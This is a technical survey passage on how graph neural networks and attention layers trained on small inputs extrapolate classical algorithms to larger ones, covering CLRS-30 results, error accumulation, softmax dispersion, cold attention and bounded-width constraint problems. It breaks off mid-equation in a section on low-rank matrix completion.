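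Supervising every step with *hints*, the correct intermediate states of the algorithm, does not always prevent such failures. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) show this in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, where they trained a graph network on breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a source by one edge per step. The hint is the set of nodes reached so far. The network carries this set forward as exact zeros and ones, along with a real-valued hidden state, and also receives each node's degree.

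The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes. On chains of 64 tightly connected groups, with 1,024 nodes in all, networks from 6 of 23 training runs followed the search exactly at first but then marked nodes as reached too early. All six had reproduced every hint on every training graph. One of them was exact until step 16 but had marked every node as reached by step 17.

The hints couldn't rule this out because 99% of the training graphs were at most five steps deep. After step five, only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes were still unreached, so nearly every later hint was "reached". Two rules fit these hints equally well: "a node is reached if a neighbor was", and the same rule with "or if the hidden state has drifted far enough" added.

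High degrees, which were rare in training, caused the drift. Raising the degree input for one network from 1.6 to 3.0 (in units of eight neighbors) made it fail at step 2 instead of step 48. On mazes about 400 steps deep, where degrees are low, all 23 networks were correct. Resetting the hidden state every four steps fixed five of the six failures, and the sixth network had already failed by step five. Fixing the degree input at a typical value, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training set, eliminated all the failures. With the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues, 5 of 23 runs still failed.

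The study covers only one algorithm, and the degree input does not fully explain the errors. Some of the benchmark's standard networks, which don't receive that input, also marked nodes as reached too early, and these errors began at nearly the same step on sparse and dense graphs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not identify the cause.

### How errors accumulate

Even a nearly correct step can be inadequate for a long computation. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is

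$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, five steps succeed 99.5% of the time, so tests on small problems would barely reveal how errors accumulate over longer runs. For 1,000 steps to succeed 99% of the time, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per step. Treating errors as independent is crude, since a network that repeats one rule may make the same mistake at every step or at none. The calculation also assumes that later steps can't correct a mistake, which can be false if the network converges to a fixed point.

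Suppose that the error in the state starts at zero, and that each step multiplies it by $a$ and adds a new error of at most $\delta$. After 1,000 steps, the error can reach $1000\,\delta$ if $a = 1$, and about two million times $\delta$ if $a = 1.01$. But if $a = 0.9$, it never exceeds $\delta/(1-0.9) = 10\,\delta$, however long the network runs. Errors behave this way near an attracting fixed point. A network can also recover from larger errors. When Bansal and colleagues erased the internal state of a network that had already solved a maze, the network solved it again. This protection requires a fixed point that gives the right answer and a state that stays close enough to be attracted to it.

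Restricting the state to discrete values also prevents errors from accumulating across steps. If every entry of the state must be 0 or 1, rounding removes any error smaller than one half, so the next step starts from a correct state. In breadth-first search, a node's update depends only on whether the node has been reached and whether any of its neighbors has, which gives four cases. Small graphs contain all four, and a network that handles each one correctly, whatever the rest of its input, will be right after any number of steps.

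The rounding has to cover everything that passes from one step to the next. In the networks that failed on breadth-first search, the set of reached nodes was already discrete, but the hidden state was not. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the hidden state in both training and testing, all 23 networks were correct on the deep chains. They still made mistakes on large random graphs, where the degree input often took values rare or absent in training.

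## How well networks trained on small inputs run textbook algorithms on larger ones

Breadth-first search, where some of those networks failed, is one of thirty algorithms in CLRS-30, the standard benchmark for *neural algorithmic reasoners* (networks trained to carry out classical algorithms). The benchmark measures *size generalization*, which is accuracy on inputs larger than any seen in training. Models train on inputs of at most 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64. The best average test score started at no more than about 60% in 2022 and had reached 98%, without hints, by November 2026.

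### The benchmark

In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) took their algorithms from *Introduction to Algorithms*, the textbook known as CLRS. They considered 94 algorithms and data structures and kept 30: twelve on graphs, four for sorting, three for searching, and the rest for strings, geometry, scheduling and similar problems. They left out NP-hard problems, which have no known fast exact algorithm, because they wanted to generate correct answers reliably for large inputs. They also left out tasks with numerical answers. In the shortest-path tasks, for example, a network picks out the edges on the shortest routes, so it can score perfectly even if its distances are slightly wrong, as long as it ranks the routes correctly.

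Every input is a graph. In sorting, each number in the list is a node, and the network has to predict a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order. In string matching, each character is a node. The usual model applies a GNN once per step of the algorithm and uses small task-specific networks to encode the input and produce the answer.

The benchmark also supplies hints. For depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up, the hints record whether each node is undiscovered, discovered or finished, and when its status changed. A model trained with hints predicts the next set at each step and uses its predictions as input to the following one. It doesn't receive the correct hints during testing, so early mistakes can affect every later step.

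The score is roughly the share of individual answers, such as single pointers, that are right, not the share of inputs the network solves completely. If each of 64 pointers were right 97% of the time, independently, only 14% of lists would be fully sorted. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher, but a network that averages 97% can still get many lists wrong.

### From 60% to 98%

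*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports that the best of five baselines from 2022 already averaged 96.6% on inputs of the training size, 16 items. The difficulty was almost entirely in going from 16 items to 64.

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, raised the average score on 64-item inputs by more than 20 percentage points. Several of their changes removed regularities that hold only at the training size. The original training inputs all had 16 items, so the team mixed in smaller ones and varied the density of the graphs, which also varied the number of steps the algorithms took. The benchmark numbered the nodes with evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and in string matching a network could learn that the pattern always took up the same part of that range. Spacing the values randomly while keeping their order prevented this. In sorting tasks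 with larger inputs, networks often produced pointers that didn't form a valid ordering, so the team added an output step that pushed them toward one. They also trained a single network on all thirty tasks, and on average it matched networks trained on one task each.

FloydNet made the next large improvement by storing a vector for every ordered pair of nodes, not just for every node. To update the pair $(i, k)$, it combines the vectors for $(i, j)$ and $(j, k)$ for each possible intermediate node $j$. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm has the same structure, since it finds the distance from $i$ to $k$ by checking whether a route through each $j$ is shorter. FloydNet learns how to combine the vectors and how much weight to give each $j$. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so each layer computes about 262,000 combinations for 64 nodes.

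Training on a continuous supply of new examples rather than the benchmark's fixed dataset raised FloydNet's average score from 90.13% to 96.64%. Its accuracy on the Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matcher rose from 27% to 99%.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) went slightly further with *cold attention*, which also works on pairs but relies partly on exact comparisons instead of weighted averages. It is trained only on final answers.

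| Model | Average at 64 items | Hints | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2022 | 80.04% | Yes | One per task |
| FloydNet, January 2026 | 96.64% | On 10 tasks | One per task |
| FloydNet without hints | 94.8% | No | One per task |
| Cold attention, November 2026 | 97.04% | No | One per task |
| Cold attention, shared | 97.20% | No | One for all thirty |
| Cold attention, adapted | 97.98% | No | Setting chosen per task |

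Yu and colleagues list the first figure for that model, and the third is the average of their thirty scores without hints. Mohsenvand made some of the choices behind the last figure after seeing results, so 97.20% is safer to compare with other models' scores.

Small differences in this table may not mean much. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained the network of Ibarz and colleagues and got an average of 83.63%, more than three points above the listed figure. On depth-first search, their retrained network scored about 60%, compared with the listed 100%. Training the network to reconstruct its own input state as an extra task raised the average to 87.11%. When they also hid part of the state, the average was 88.41% for the best of five settings.

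It is also unclear how much hints help. In FloydNet's runs, they raised the score on depth-first search from 75% to 100% but lowered the score on binary search from 94% to 25%. The comparison isn't fair, because predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks with hints had 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. Even with 8 layers, nine tasks ran out of memory when hints were used.

### What the average hides

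The network of Ibarz and colleagues averaged 80% accuracy across thirty tasks, but its accuracy on individual tasks varied widely. It scored above 97% on seven, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford. It scored 0.5% on quickselect, which finds the item of a given rank in a list, and 20% on the Knuth-Morris-Pratt matcher. Five of the tasks accounted for 57% of the accuracy it lost.

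A design that suits one algorithm can be wrong for another, as with the aggregation in shortest paths, so a network with a higher average can still do much worse on single tasks. Yu and colleagues list a model called RANR that combines messages with a recurrent network instead of a maximum. Its average was 75.78%, about four points below that of the network of Ibarz and colleagues. RANR did much better on quickselect, reaching 87%, but it reached only 25% on choosing the best order for multiplying a chain of matrices, where the other network had 92%.

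FloydNet has a perfect score on 13 tasks, and six others account for over three quarters of its remaining errors. Among them are two that are also hard for cold attention:

- **Strong components.** The task is to find groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. FloydNet scored 90%. Mohsenvand traces cold attention's errors to situations that small training graphs rarely contain. To find them, he changed small graphs one edge at a time and kept those on which several trained networks disagreed. Adding these graphs to the training set raised the score from 90.0% to 97.1%.
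- **Optimal search trees.** The task is to arrange keys so that the average lookup is as short as possible. FloydNet scored 83% with hints and 75% without. According to Mohsenvand, the solution requires a recurrence that gradient descent does not find.

Cold attention's other two main weaknesses are string matching, which needs a count that its layer can't store, and deciding whether two line segments cross, a weakness Mohsenvand has not fixed. FloydNet scores above 99% on segment intersection and Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching, so these tasks are not hard for every architecture.

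The result on strong components supports the coverage requirement from the sine-wave experiments. Adding more examples of the usual kind might eventually cover the missing situations, but choosing examples on which the candidate networks disagree covers them faster. Someone has to label the chosen examples, which is easy here because the graphs are small.

### Larger sizes

Going from 16 to 64 items is only a fourfold increase, but *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) tests four of the tasks, and two new ones, on graphs up to 100 times the training size. In a similar test, Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on 16-node graphs and ran it on random graphs with 160 nodes. Without hints, it labeled 100% of nodes correctly for breadth-first search, 99.3% for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and 97.6% for minimum spanning trees (the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every node).

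Results on depth-first search were much worse. The version with hints, which had been perfect at 64 nodes, got 26.4% of nodes right at 160, while the version without hints got 60.6%. The two tests may differ in more than size, but the network clearly hadn't learned the algorithm, despite its perfect score at four times the training size. In further tests on up to 256 items, FloydNet also generally did better without hints. Cold attention, in the setting suited to comparisons, was right on every depth-first search graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

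Guaranteeing correctness at every input size requires a network whose steps can be checked. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) uses discrete node states and has each node select one message instead of blending several. This leaves finitely many possible updates, and checking each one can prove that the network is correct on inputs of any size. The method achieves perfect test scores even when one network learns several tasks together.

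However, the method needs the correct state at every step of training, and it runs for the true number of steps. When the network trains on breadth-first search without these states, called hints, it labels only 79% of nodes correctly on 64-node graphs, according to Mohsenvand. Making the states discrete is not enough for the network to learn which ones to use.

### Other kinds of graph and harder problems

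In CLRS-30, training and test inputs are meant to differ only in size. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also changed the type of graph. It trained networks on the final answers to seven graph problems, with a million 16-node graphs for each dataset, and tested them on 128-node graphs. At the hardest of three difficulty levels, all the training graphs had edges placed uniformly at random, while all the test graphs came from five other generators, including one that produces graphs with a few highly connected hubs.

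Performance depended more on the problem than on the change in graph type. The networks were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false answers. The best F1 score for finding *bridges*, edges whose removal disconnects part of the graph, was 0.98 at the easiest level and 0.97 at the hardest. For finding the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other, it was 0.54 at both levels. The exception was maximum flow, where the best network's error roughly doubled from the easiest level to the hardest.

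Stoll and colleagues also tested two of the trained networks on graphs of up to 512 nodes, using one training run for each. One network's score on matching nodes into pairs fell from 0.70 at 128 nodes to 0.58 at 384, while the other's score on minimum spanning trees rose from 0.61 to 0.88 at 512. Stoll and colleagues suggest that the rise may come from changes in the average number of neighbors per node, because they kept the graph generators' settings fixed as the graphs grew. Larger inputs are therefore not always harder, and a good score on them may partly reflect such side effects.

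The *knapsack problem*, a harder case, is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a capacity. In *KNARsack*, Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) trained one network to fill in the table of a standard algorithm and another to read the solution from it. The training problems had at most 16 items and a capacity of at most 16.

| Items | Capacity | Items classified correctly (micro-F1) | Whole solutions correct |
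|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| 32 | 32 | 92.5% | 51.0% |
| 64 | 16 | 93.9% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 64 | 66.8% | 0% |

The two measures can rank models differently. With 16 items and a capacity of 64, a network that predicted the solution directly classified more items correctly than an earlier version of the two-network system (94.3% against 78.5%) but found fewer complete solutions (25.0% against 43.8%). CLRS-30 reports only item-level scores.

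Two design choices affected extrapolation. The values in the table grow with the size of the problem, so Požgaj and colleagues used a network whose answer doesn't change when every item value is multiplied by the same number. This raised the share of complete solutions with 64 items and a capacity of 16 from 13.5% to 61.5%. They also left the item values out of the second network's input, where they were not necessary. When the values were included, the network predicted the solution from them instead of following the table, which worked on small problems but failed on larger ones.

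FloydNet's strongest result on a hard problem is on the traveling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through every node. Yu and colleagues trained it on graphs of up to 100 nodes with random distances and tested it on graphs of 101 to 200 nodes. With ten attempts per graph, it found an optimal tour for 99.8% of graphs, compared with 38.8% for Linkern, a standard heuristic. When they kept only graphs that probably had a single optimal tour, the figures were 92.6% and 15.7%.

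This is good evidence that a network can extrapolate on an NP-hard problem, although only to twice the training size. An exact solver took over a million processor-core hours to label 40 million graphs, and it also had to solve the larger graphs so that Yu and colleagues could score the network. Without the solver, they could have compared FloydNet's tours with Linkern's but not known how often FloydNet's were optimal, because checking that a tour is the shortest is much harder than checking that it is valid.

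### Right answers by another route

A network can get the right answer without following the algorithm that produced its hints. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* tested for this on insertion sort, which takes the numbers in a list one at a time and moves each to its place among those already sorted. The study trained the standard CLRS model, then applied the model's output stage after every step as if that step were the last.

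By step 4, the model's internal state gave the correct order for 32 of 64 lists of 16 numbers. By step 10 it did so for 52, although insertion sort finished none of the lists before step 14. The model also predicted its hints poorly throughout, so it was evidently sorting by some other method. The recorded run lasted only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of what Huang and colleagues used, so the hint predictions might have improved with more training.

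In the sorting task, each number has to point to the one before it in sorted order, which is the largest of all the smaller numbers. A network can in principle find that number in a single round if every node receives messages from every other node and aggregates them with a maximum. Insertion sort needs many rounds because it works through the list in sequence. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (2023) compared sequential algorithms such as bubble sort with parallel ones for the same tasks, and *SALSA-CLRS* cites it as evidence that networks learn the parallel ones more efficiently and extrapolate better with them.

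The shortcut is therefore not necessarily a problem, because "point to the largest smaller number" is correct for lists of any length. A network that learned it exactly would extrapolate perfectly while getting every hint wrong. But a network may instead learn a method that works only on short lists, and we couldn't detect this from its answers on those lists or its disagreement with the hints.

Forcing a network to follow insertion sort took a lot of built-in knowledge. The study's own model keeps the numbers in a chain, receives the result of every comparison between neighbors, and gives each node one of six states that mark its role in the algorithm. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128. It also needed a separate training signal for whether the current number had reached its place. Without that signal, it sorted no lists, even at length 16, although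 it had access to the necessary information and still had the correct states and values at every step.

### Choosing designs with the larger problems in view

CLRS-30 makes extrapolation unusually easy to study because its algorithms are known. A program can produce exact labels for inputs of any size, and researchers can add as many small examples as they like, inspect the intermediate steps, and write new examples for the situations that a network gets wrong. None of this would be possible for problems that people can't solve.

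The high scores also depend indirectly on answers to the larger problems. The networks trained only on small inputs, but their designers could see how each version did on the 64-item test and keep what worked. For example, Huang and colleagues reported the best of several settings, and Mohsenvand made some choices after seeing results. This is a legitimate way to find good architectures, and chance probably explains little of a design's success across thirty different algorithms. But it uses answers that someone with only small problems would not have, as did choosing features for the sine wave by their accuracy just beyond the training window. Scores at the training size would have been a poor substitute, since the baseline that scored best at that size in 2022 still lost much of its accuracy at 64 items.

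## Why accuracy falls as inputs grow

In most of the CLRS-30 graph tasks, an edge joins each pair of nodes with probability one half, so a node has 7.5 neighbors on average in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. A network trained on the smaller graphs then has to process nodes with more neighbors than any in its training data, and to pick the right neighbor from among them.

### Local structure that depends on size

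In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) define a node's *$d$-pattern* as what a GNN can detect around the node in $d$ rounds. If all nodes start with the same features, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbors. A $d$-round GNN gives the same output to any two nodes with the same $d$-pattern. For any finite list of patterns, a slightly deeper GNN can give each pattern any chosen output.

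A network can be right on every pattern in the small graphs and wrong by any amount on patterns that occur only in large ones. If every large graph contains at least one new pattern, some network has zero error on the small graphs and fails on all the large ones. This theorem proves only that such a network exists, and training may or may not find it.

For a very simple network, one can work out what training finds. Suppose a one-round linear GNN has to count the edges of a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. Its prediction has the form

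$$c\,n + 2w\,m,$$

where $c$ and $w$ are learned, and it is right on every graph only if $c = 0$ and $w = 1/2$. If every node in the training graphs has four neighbors, then $m = 2n$, and any $c$ and $w$ with $c + 4w = 2$ fit perfectly. One such solution is $c = 2$ and $w = 0$, which ignores the edges and doubles the number of nodes. On graphs with eight neighbors per node, it returns half the right answer. Gradient descent stops at the solution closest to its random starting point, which is almost never the general one. Larger training graphs don't help if their nodes also have four neighbors, whereas small graphs with a different ratio of nodes to edges do.

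Yehudai and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. They labeled random graphs with the outputs of a fixed GNN, which guaranteed that a solution valid at every size existed, and trained a second GNN on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes. With an edge probability of 0.3, the error grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. The error stayed much lower when they reduced the edge probability to keep the average degree constant. On 100-node graphs, the error was lowest at an edge probability of 0.15, where the average degree is about 15, close to that of the training graphs.

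They also trained networks on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets of molecules and social networks. Accuracy averaged 70.0% on held-out small graphs and 63.5% on the largest tenth. Pretraining the networks to describe local patterns in both the small graphs and unlabeled large ones raised accuracy on the largest tenth to 67.5%. This is modest evidence that unlabeled examples of the larger inputs can help.

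Keeping the degree constant is not enough for algorithms with many steps, because the answer at a node may depend on the entire graph. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, point out that analyzing local patterns isn't useful in that case. They tested the effects of size and degree separately, using graphs in which every node has the same degree. One test doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept four neighbors per node. The other kept 32 nodes and doubled the neighbors per node from four to eight.

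| Algorithm | More nodes: answers right | More nodes: whole graphs right | More neighbors: answers right | More neighbors: whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 81.8% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 81.6% |
| Prim (minimum spanning tree) | 95.3% | 53.2% | 85.7% | 4.5% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.5% | 0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Average of nine algorithms | 87.9% | 50.8% | 86.9% | 57.8% |

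Accuracy on depth-first search fell mainly because of the extra nodes, which make the search longer, while accuracy on Prim's algorithm fell mainly because of the extra neighbors. Neither change alone explains the drop across algorithms.

Other features of a graph can also affect accuracy. One network that Mahdavi and colleagues tested scored 98% on finding bridges in the 64-node CLRS-30 test, where the bridges mostly lay on chains hanging off a large cluster. They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs from two random clusters. In the first graph of each pair, a single edge joined the clusters and was therefore a bridge. In the second, another edge also joined them, so the original edge was no longer a bridge. Guessing would classify that edge correctly in both graphs for about 250 pairs. The network did so for only seven, so it had apparently learned to recognize the chains.

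### Attention spread over more candidates

Many networks choose among candidates by attention, which gives candidate $i$ a score $s_i$ and the weight

$$\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

This formula is called the *softmax*, and the *temperature* $T$ controls how evenly it spreads the weight. Suppose the best of $n$ candidates leads all the others by a margin $\Delta$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the best candidate's term gives its weight as

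$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

The best of $n$ candidates is sure to receive at least half the weight only if its margin $\Delta$ is at least $T\log(n-1)$, or about $T \log n$. At a margin of $5T$, the best candidate's weight is 90.8% for $n = 16$ but only 3.5% for $n = 4{,}096$. Keeping it at 90.8% for the larger $n$ would require a margin of $10.6T$, or a temperature less than half as high.

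Training could in principle produce very large margins, but they are fixed once training ends. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, the scores stay within fixed limits however long the input is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no weight at temperature $T$ can exceed $e^{\delta/T}/n$, so every weight shrinks toward zero as the input length $n$ grows.

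How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads (separate attention operations). At that length, a head with this value can give any single token at most about 7% of the weight. For the head with the largest value, 14.8, the formula sets no limit below about 2.6 million tokens.

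Spreading the weight is harmless if the answer is an average over all the items, but not if the answer depends on a single item. In *maximum retrieval*, each item has a priority and one of ten classes, and the network must return the class of the item with the highest priority. Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head on sets of at most 16 items. It was right on 98.6% of sets of 16, 53.8% of sets of 1,024 and 22.6% of sets of 4,096. At 16,384 items it reached 12.4%, barely better than guessing. Lowering the temperature whenever the weights were too spread out only raised the score at 4,096 items from 22.6% to 24.9%.

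Another remedy is to give low-scoring candidates a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of functions that do this. In one of them, the weight of candidate $i$ is $\max(0, s_i - \tau)$, where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up to one. If the best candidate leads by at least 1, then $\tau = s_{\text{best}} - 1$ and that candidate receives all the weight however many others there are, so the required margin no longer grows with $n$.

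A fixed threshold can also discard relevant items, so Vasylenko and colleagues let the network learn how to rescale its scores with length. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their method was 95.3% accurate at recalling associated items in sequences of 65,000 tokens. However, Mohsenvand reports that the method was 62.7% accurate on maximum retrieval with 4,096 items.

### Scores that are slightly wrong

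Part of the remaining error comes from the scores themselves. Mohsenvand studies *dispersion* (the spreading of weight) and two other failures, each on a task that isolates it. Mohsenvand's cold attention has the highest average on CLRS-30.

The task used to test dispersion comes from the card game SET. A network has to decide whether any two cards on the table form a valid set with a card in hand. There are 28 candidate pairs with 8 cards on the table and 66,066 with 364. Networks trained with 8 cards were right on 72.0% of deals with 364. Multiplying their scores by 2, 4 and 8, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. At zero temperature, where only the highest score counts, accuracy was 99.8%, so the learned scores were almost entirely right.

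Mohsenvand trained softmax networks for maximum retrieval on sets of at most 16 items and found that the score rose with priority but also included a small offset that differed between classes by 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range. Among 16 random priorities, the top two are about 59 thousandths apart on average, so the offsets rarely matter. Among 4,096, the average gap is about a quarter of one thousandth, and the network often ranks the items by class instead of priority. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of *resolution*. Setting the temperature to zero can't fix it, because the wrong item has the highest score. The offsets alone predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy at 4,096 items to within about half a percentage point. At some sizes, these networks were up to 18.5 points less accurate than the one Veličković and colleagues published, so the published network may have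 had smaller offsets.

The third failure is *carried error*, the drift of a real-valued state from one loop to the next. In depth-first search, a looped network has to identify each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. At training depths, the correct parent scored about 15 higher than any other candidate. At greater depths, this lead fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, and a negative lead means the network picks the wrong parent.

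### Cold attention

Cold attention has a separate remedy for each failure. To prevent dispersion, it reads the candidates at zero temperature. If three candidates have scores of 3, 3 and 1, the sum in the softmax formula is

$$e^{3/T} + e^{3/T} + e^{1/T} = e^{3/T}\left(2 + e^{-2/T}\right).$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the last term vanishes, leaving the best score, 3, and the number of candidates that share it, 2. The layer uses these two quantities directly, so it has no temperature to adjust as inputs grow.

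Like FloydNet, it updates each pair of items $(i, j)$ through every third item $k$. An item $k$ counts if it passes two learned yes-or-no tests, one on $(i, k)$ and one on $(k, j)$. The layer compares the counts from two such sets of tests and outputs only two bits, which record whether the first count is larger and whether the counts are equal. Yes-or-no tests have no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

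The other two remedies concern what the layer stores. In the full version, the layer compares the input's numbers exactly and passes on the results as bits, so the numbers never enter the learned state. This removes the offsets. At each loop, the layer also rebuilds its state from the input and the bits found so far, so the learned state carries no real-valued error forward.

This design assumes that the answer depends on the numbers only through comparisons. If so, multiplying every number in a list by 100 changes nothing the layer uses, so the larger list is effectively still inside the training range, much as the circle representation kept the sine wave inside it. Mohsenvand replaced the numbers in test inputs while preserving all the relevant comparisons, and none of 5.3 million answers changed. The assumption fails when a task requires arithmetic. For example, deciding whether two line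 segments cross requires multiplying coordinates, and the full version stayed near chance on this task even when it received a product as an extra input.

Maximum retrieval shows why one remedy is not enough. When the layer itself compares items, each item's candidates are the other items with higher priority, and the answer is the item with no candidates. The table gives accuracy on sets of 4,096 items after training on sets of at most 16.

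| Network | Read with soft weights or counts | Read at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Learned softmax scores | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Comparisons inside the layer, trained with a soft count | 42% | At least 99.96% |
| Comparisons inside the layer, trained with an exact count | – | At least 99.95% |

The soft count failed because each rival contributed a fraction instead of 0 or 1. The average contribution differed between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027, which adds up to between 5 and 11 rivals over 4,096 items. That is enough to hide the difference between having no superior rival and having one. Turning each fraction into 0 or 1 removed the problem without retraining.

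The network trained with an exact count did just as well on larger sets, and all ten of its training runs scored at least 99.95% even with 16,384 items. Its only errors were on sets where the two highest priorities were equal within the computer's numerical precision. This is extrapolation to a thousand times the training size, but the designer supplied most of the solution. A maximum is by definition the item that no other item beats, so the network only had to learn which comparisons to count.

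Mohsenvand tested rebuilding the state on a shortest-path problem with 250 nodes, the farthest of them 63 edges from the source. The training graphs had required paths of at most 15 edges. After 71 loops, all three cold networks had found the right predecessor for every node, while three networks that carried a real-valued state had found it for 58, 27 and 137 nodes. But the cold networks also had a fixed rule for adding edge lengths and keeping the smallest total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebuilding the state.

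### A dividing line among constraint problems

The strongest evidence that the layer can learn a procedure comes from two yes-or-no problems. *2-SAT* asks whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every constraint, where each constraint requires at least one of two conditions to hold. *Two-coloring* asks whether one can color a graph's nodes with two colors so that neighbors always differ.

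Every 2-SAT constraint is an implication. "Not $x$, or $y$" means that $x$ forces $y$. If $y$ in turn forces not-$x$, then $x$ forces not-$x$, so $x$ must be false. If not-$x$ also forces $x$, the constraints contradict each other. A network can find such contradictions by joining implications. From "$x$ forces $y$" and "$y$ forces $z$" it derives "$x$ forces $z$". If each loop joins the chains found by the previous loop, the chains double in length each time.

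Mohsenvand trained the layer on final answers only, with at most 16 variables for 2-SAT and 32 for two-coloring. At 500 variables, the layers from three training runs per problem answered every test case correctly, except for one 2-SAT case in one run. The hardest 2-SAT cases contained contradictions 256 to 511 implications deep, compared with at most 16 in training. Each doubling of the depth required about one more loop, as expected from the joining procedure.

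An earlier 2-SAT run scored only 55% at 500 variables, where guessing gives 50%. The network had learned a rule that found contradictions up to about 24 to 31 implications deep, and extra loops did not help. Lowering the learning rate raised the score to 68%, and also reducing the training loops on the largest training problems from 9–12 to 7–8 raised it to 100%. When the network had more loops than it needed, it could fit the training problems without learning to double the length of its chains. Mohsenvand made these changes after the earlier run failed on the large problems, so the answers to those problems influenced the training method.

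Mohsenvand also proves which constraint problems the layer can decide at every size. These are the problems with *bounded width*, in which every contradiction can be found by checking small groups of variables and repeatedly ruling out combinations of values. Libor Barto proved that for these problems it is enough to check pairs of variables through a third. The value $a$ for $x$ and the value $b$ for $y$ are incompatible if some third variable $z$ has no value that fits with both. The layer can store each incompatible pair of values as a bit that never turns off, so the process must end. With two values per variable, it takes at most $4n^2 + 2$ loops for $n$ variables, though the trained 2-SAT networks needed only 10 to 12 at $n = 500$.

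2-SAT and two-coloring have bounded width, but parity equations with three variables do not. One such equation requires $x + y + z$ to be even. For any values of $x$ and $y$, some $z$ satisfies it, so the equation alone rules out no pair of values. A contradiction may appear only when many equations are added. For example, if every variable occurs in exactly two equations, the left sides add up to an even number, so there is no solution if the right sides add up to an odd number. Elimination from school algebra solves these systems quickly, so the obstacle is the layer's local checking, not the difficulty of the problem.

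The theorem shows that a network can't solve problems without bounded width if it compares variables only in this way and can't use their positions in the input. More loops, different weights or a separate network for each size would not help. In a test with random weights, the layer gave exactly the same output for solvable and unsolvable parity systems. The theorem doesn't cover networks that receive positions, but a version with positions failed to fit even its training examples.

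The theorem shows that a problem can be decided only in the sense that suitable weights exist. The first 2-SAT run shows that training can fail to find them.

### Checking a trained network, and the cost

Mohsenvand proved that trained networks were right at every input size on one task. A frozen language model read sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the networks working alongside it had to answer whether one person was another's ancestor. After training on questions with at most 16 statements, the networks correctly answered every test question with 1,000 statements in the main experiment, where the 7-billion-parameter language model alone scored 44%.

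Because these networks store only a few bits per pair, one can list everything a single loop can do. Two finite checks on that list then show whether a network answers correctly for any number of statements, provided the language model reads the sentences correctly and nobody is their own ancestor. All 20 networks that had learned the task passed, and the five that had not learned it failed. The checks remove the need for large labeled problems only because they compare the network with a known rule, the definition of "ancestor". They could not be used to find the right rule for a problem that nobody can solve.

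As with FloydNet, the layer's computation in each loop grows with the cube of the input size. Each of its 128 channels processes 4,096 combinations for 16 items and 125 million for 500. A text of 100,000 tokens would require $10^{15}$ per channel if every token were an item. Some problems also need many loops. Mohsenvand proves that the number of loops for depth-first search must grow much faster than the logarithm of the graph's size, unless every problem with a fast sequential algorithm also has a very fast parallel one, which most computer scientists doubt.

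## Filling in unseen combinations with low-rank structure

An input can lie outside the training range just by combining familiar parts in a new way, like a camel on grass for a network that has seen camels only in deserts. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) treat such problems as filling in a missing block of a table.

Suppose the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is the number of hours a worker needs for a job. The experienced workers have done both the old jobs and the new ones, but the recruits have done only the old ones. The table then has four blocks,

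$$M = \begin{pmatrix} M_{11} & M_{12} \\ M_{21} & M_{22} \end{pmatrix},$$

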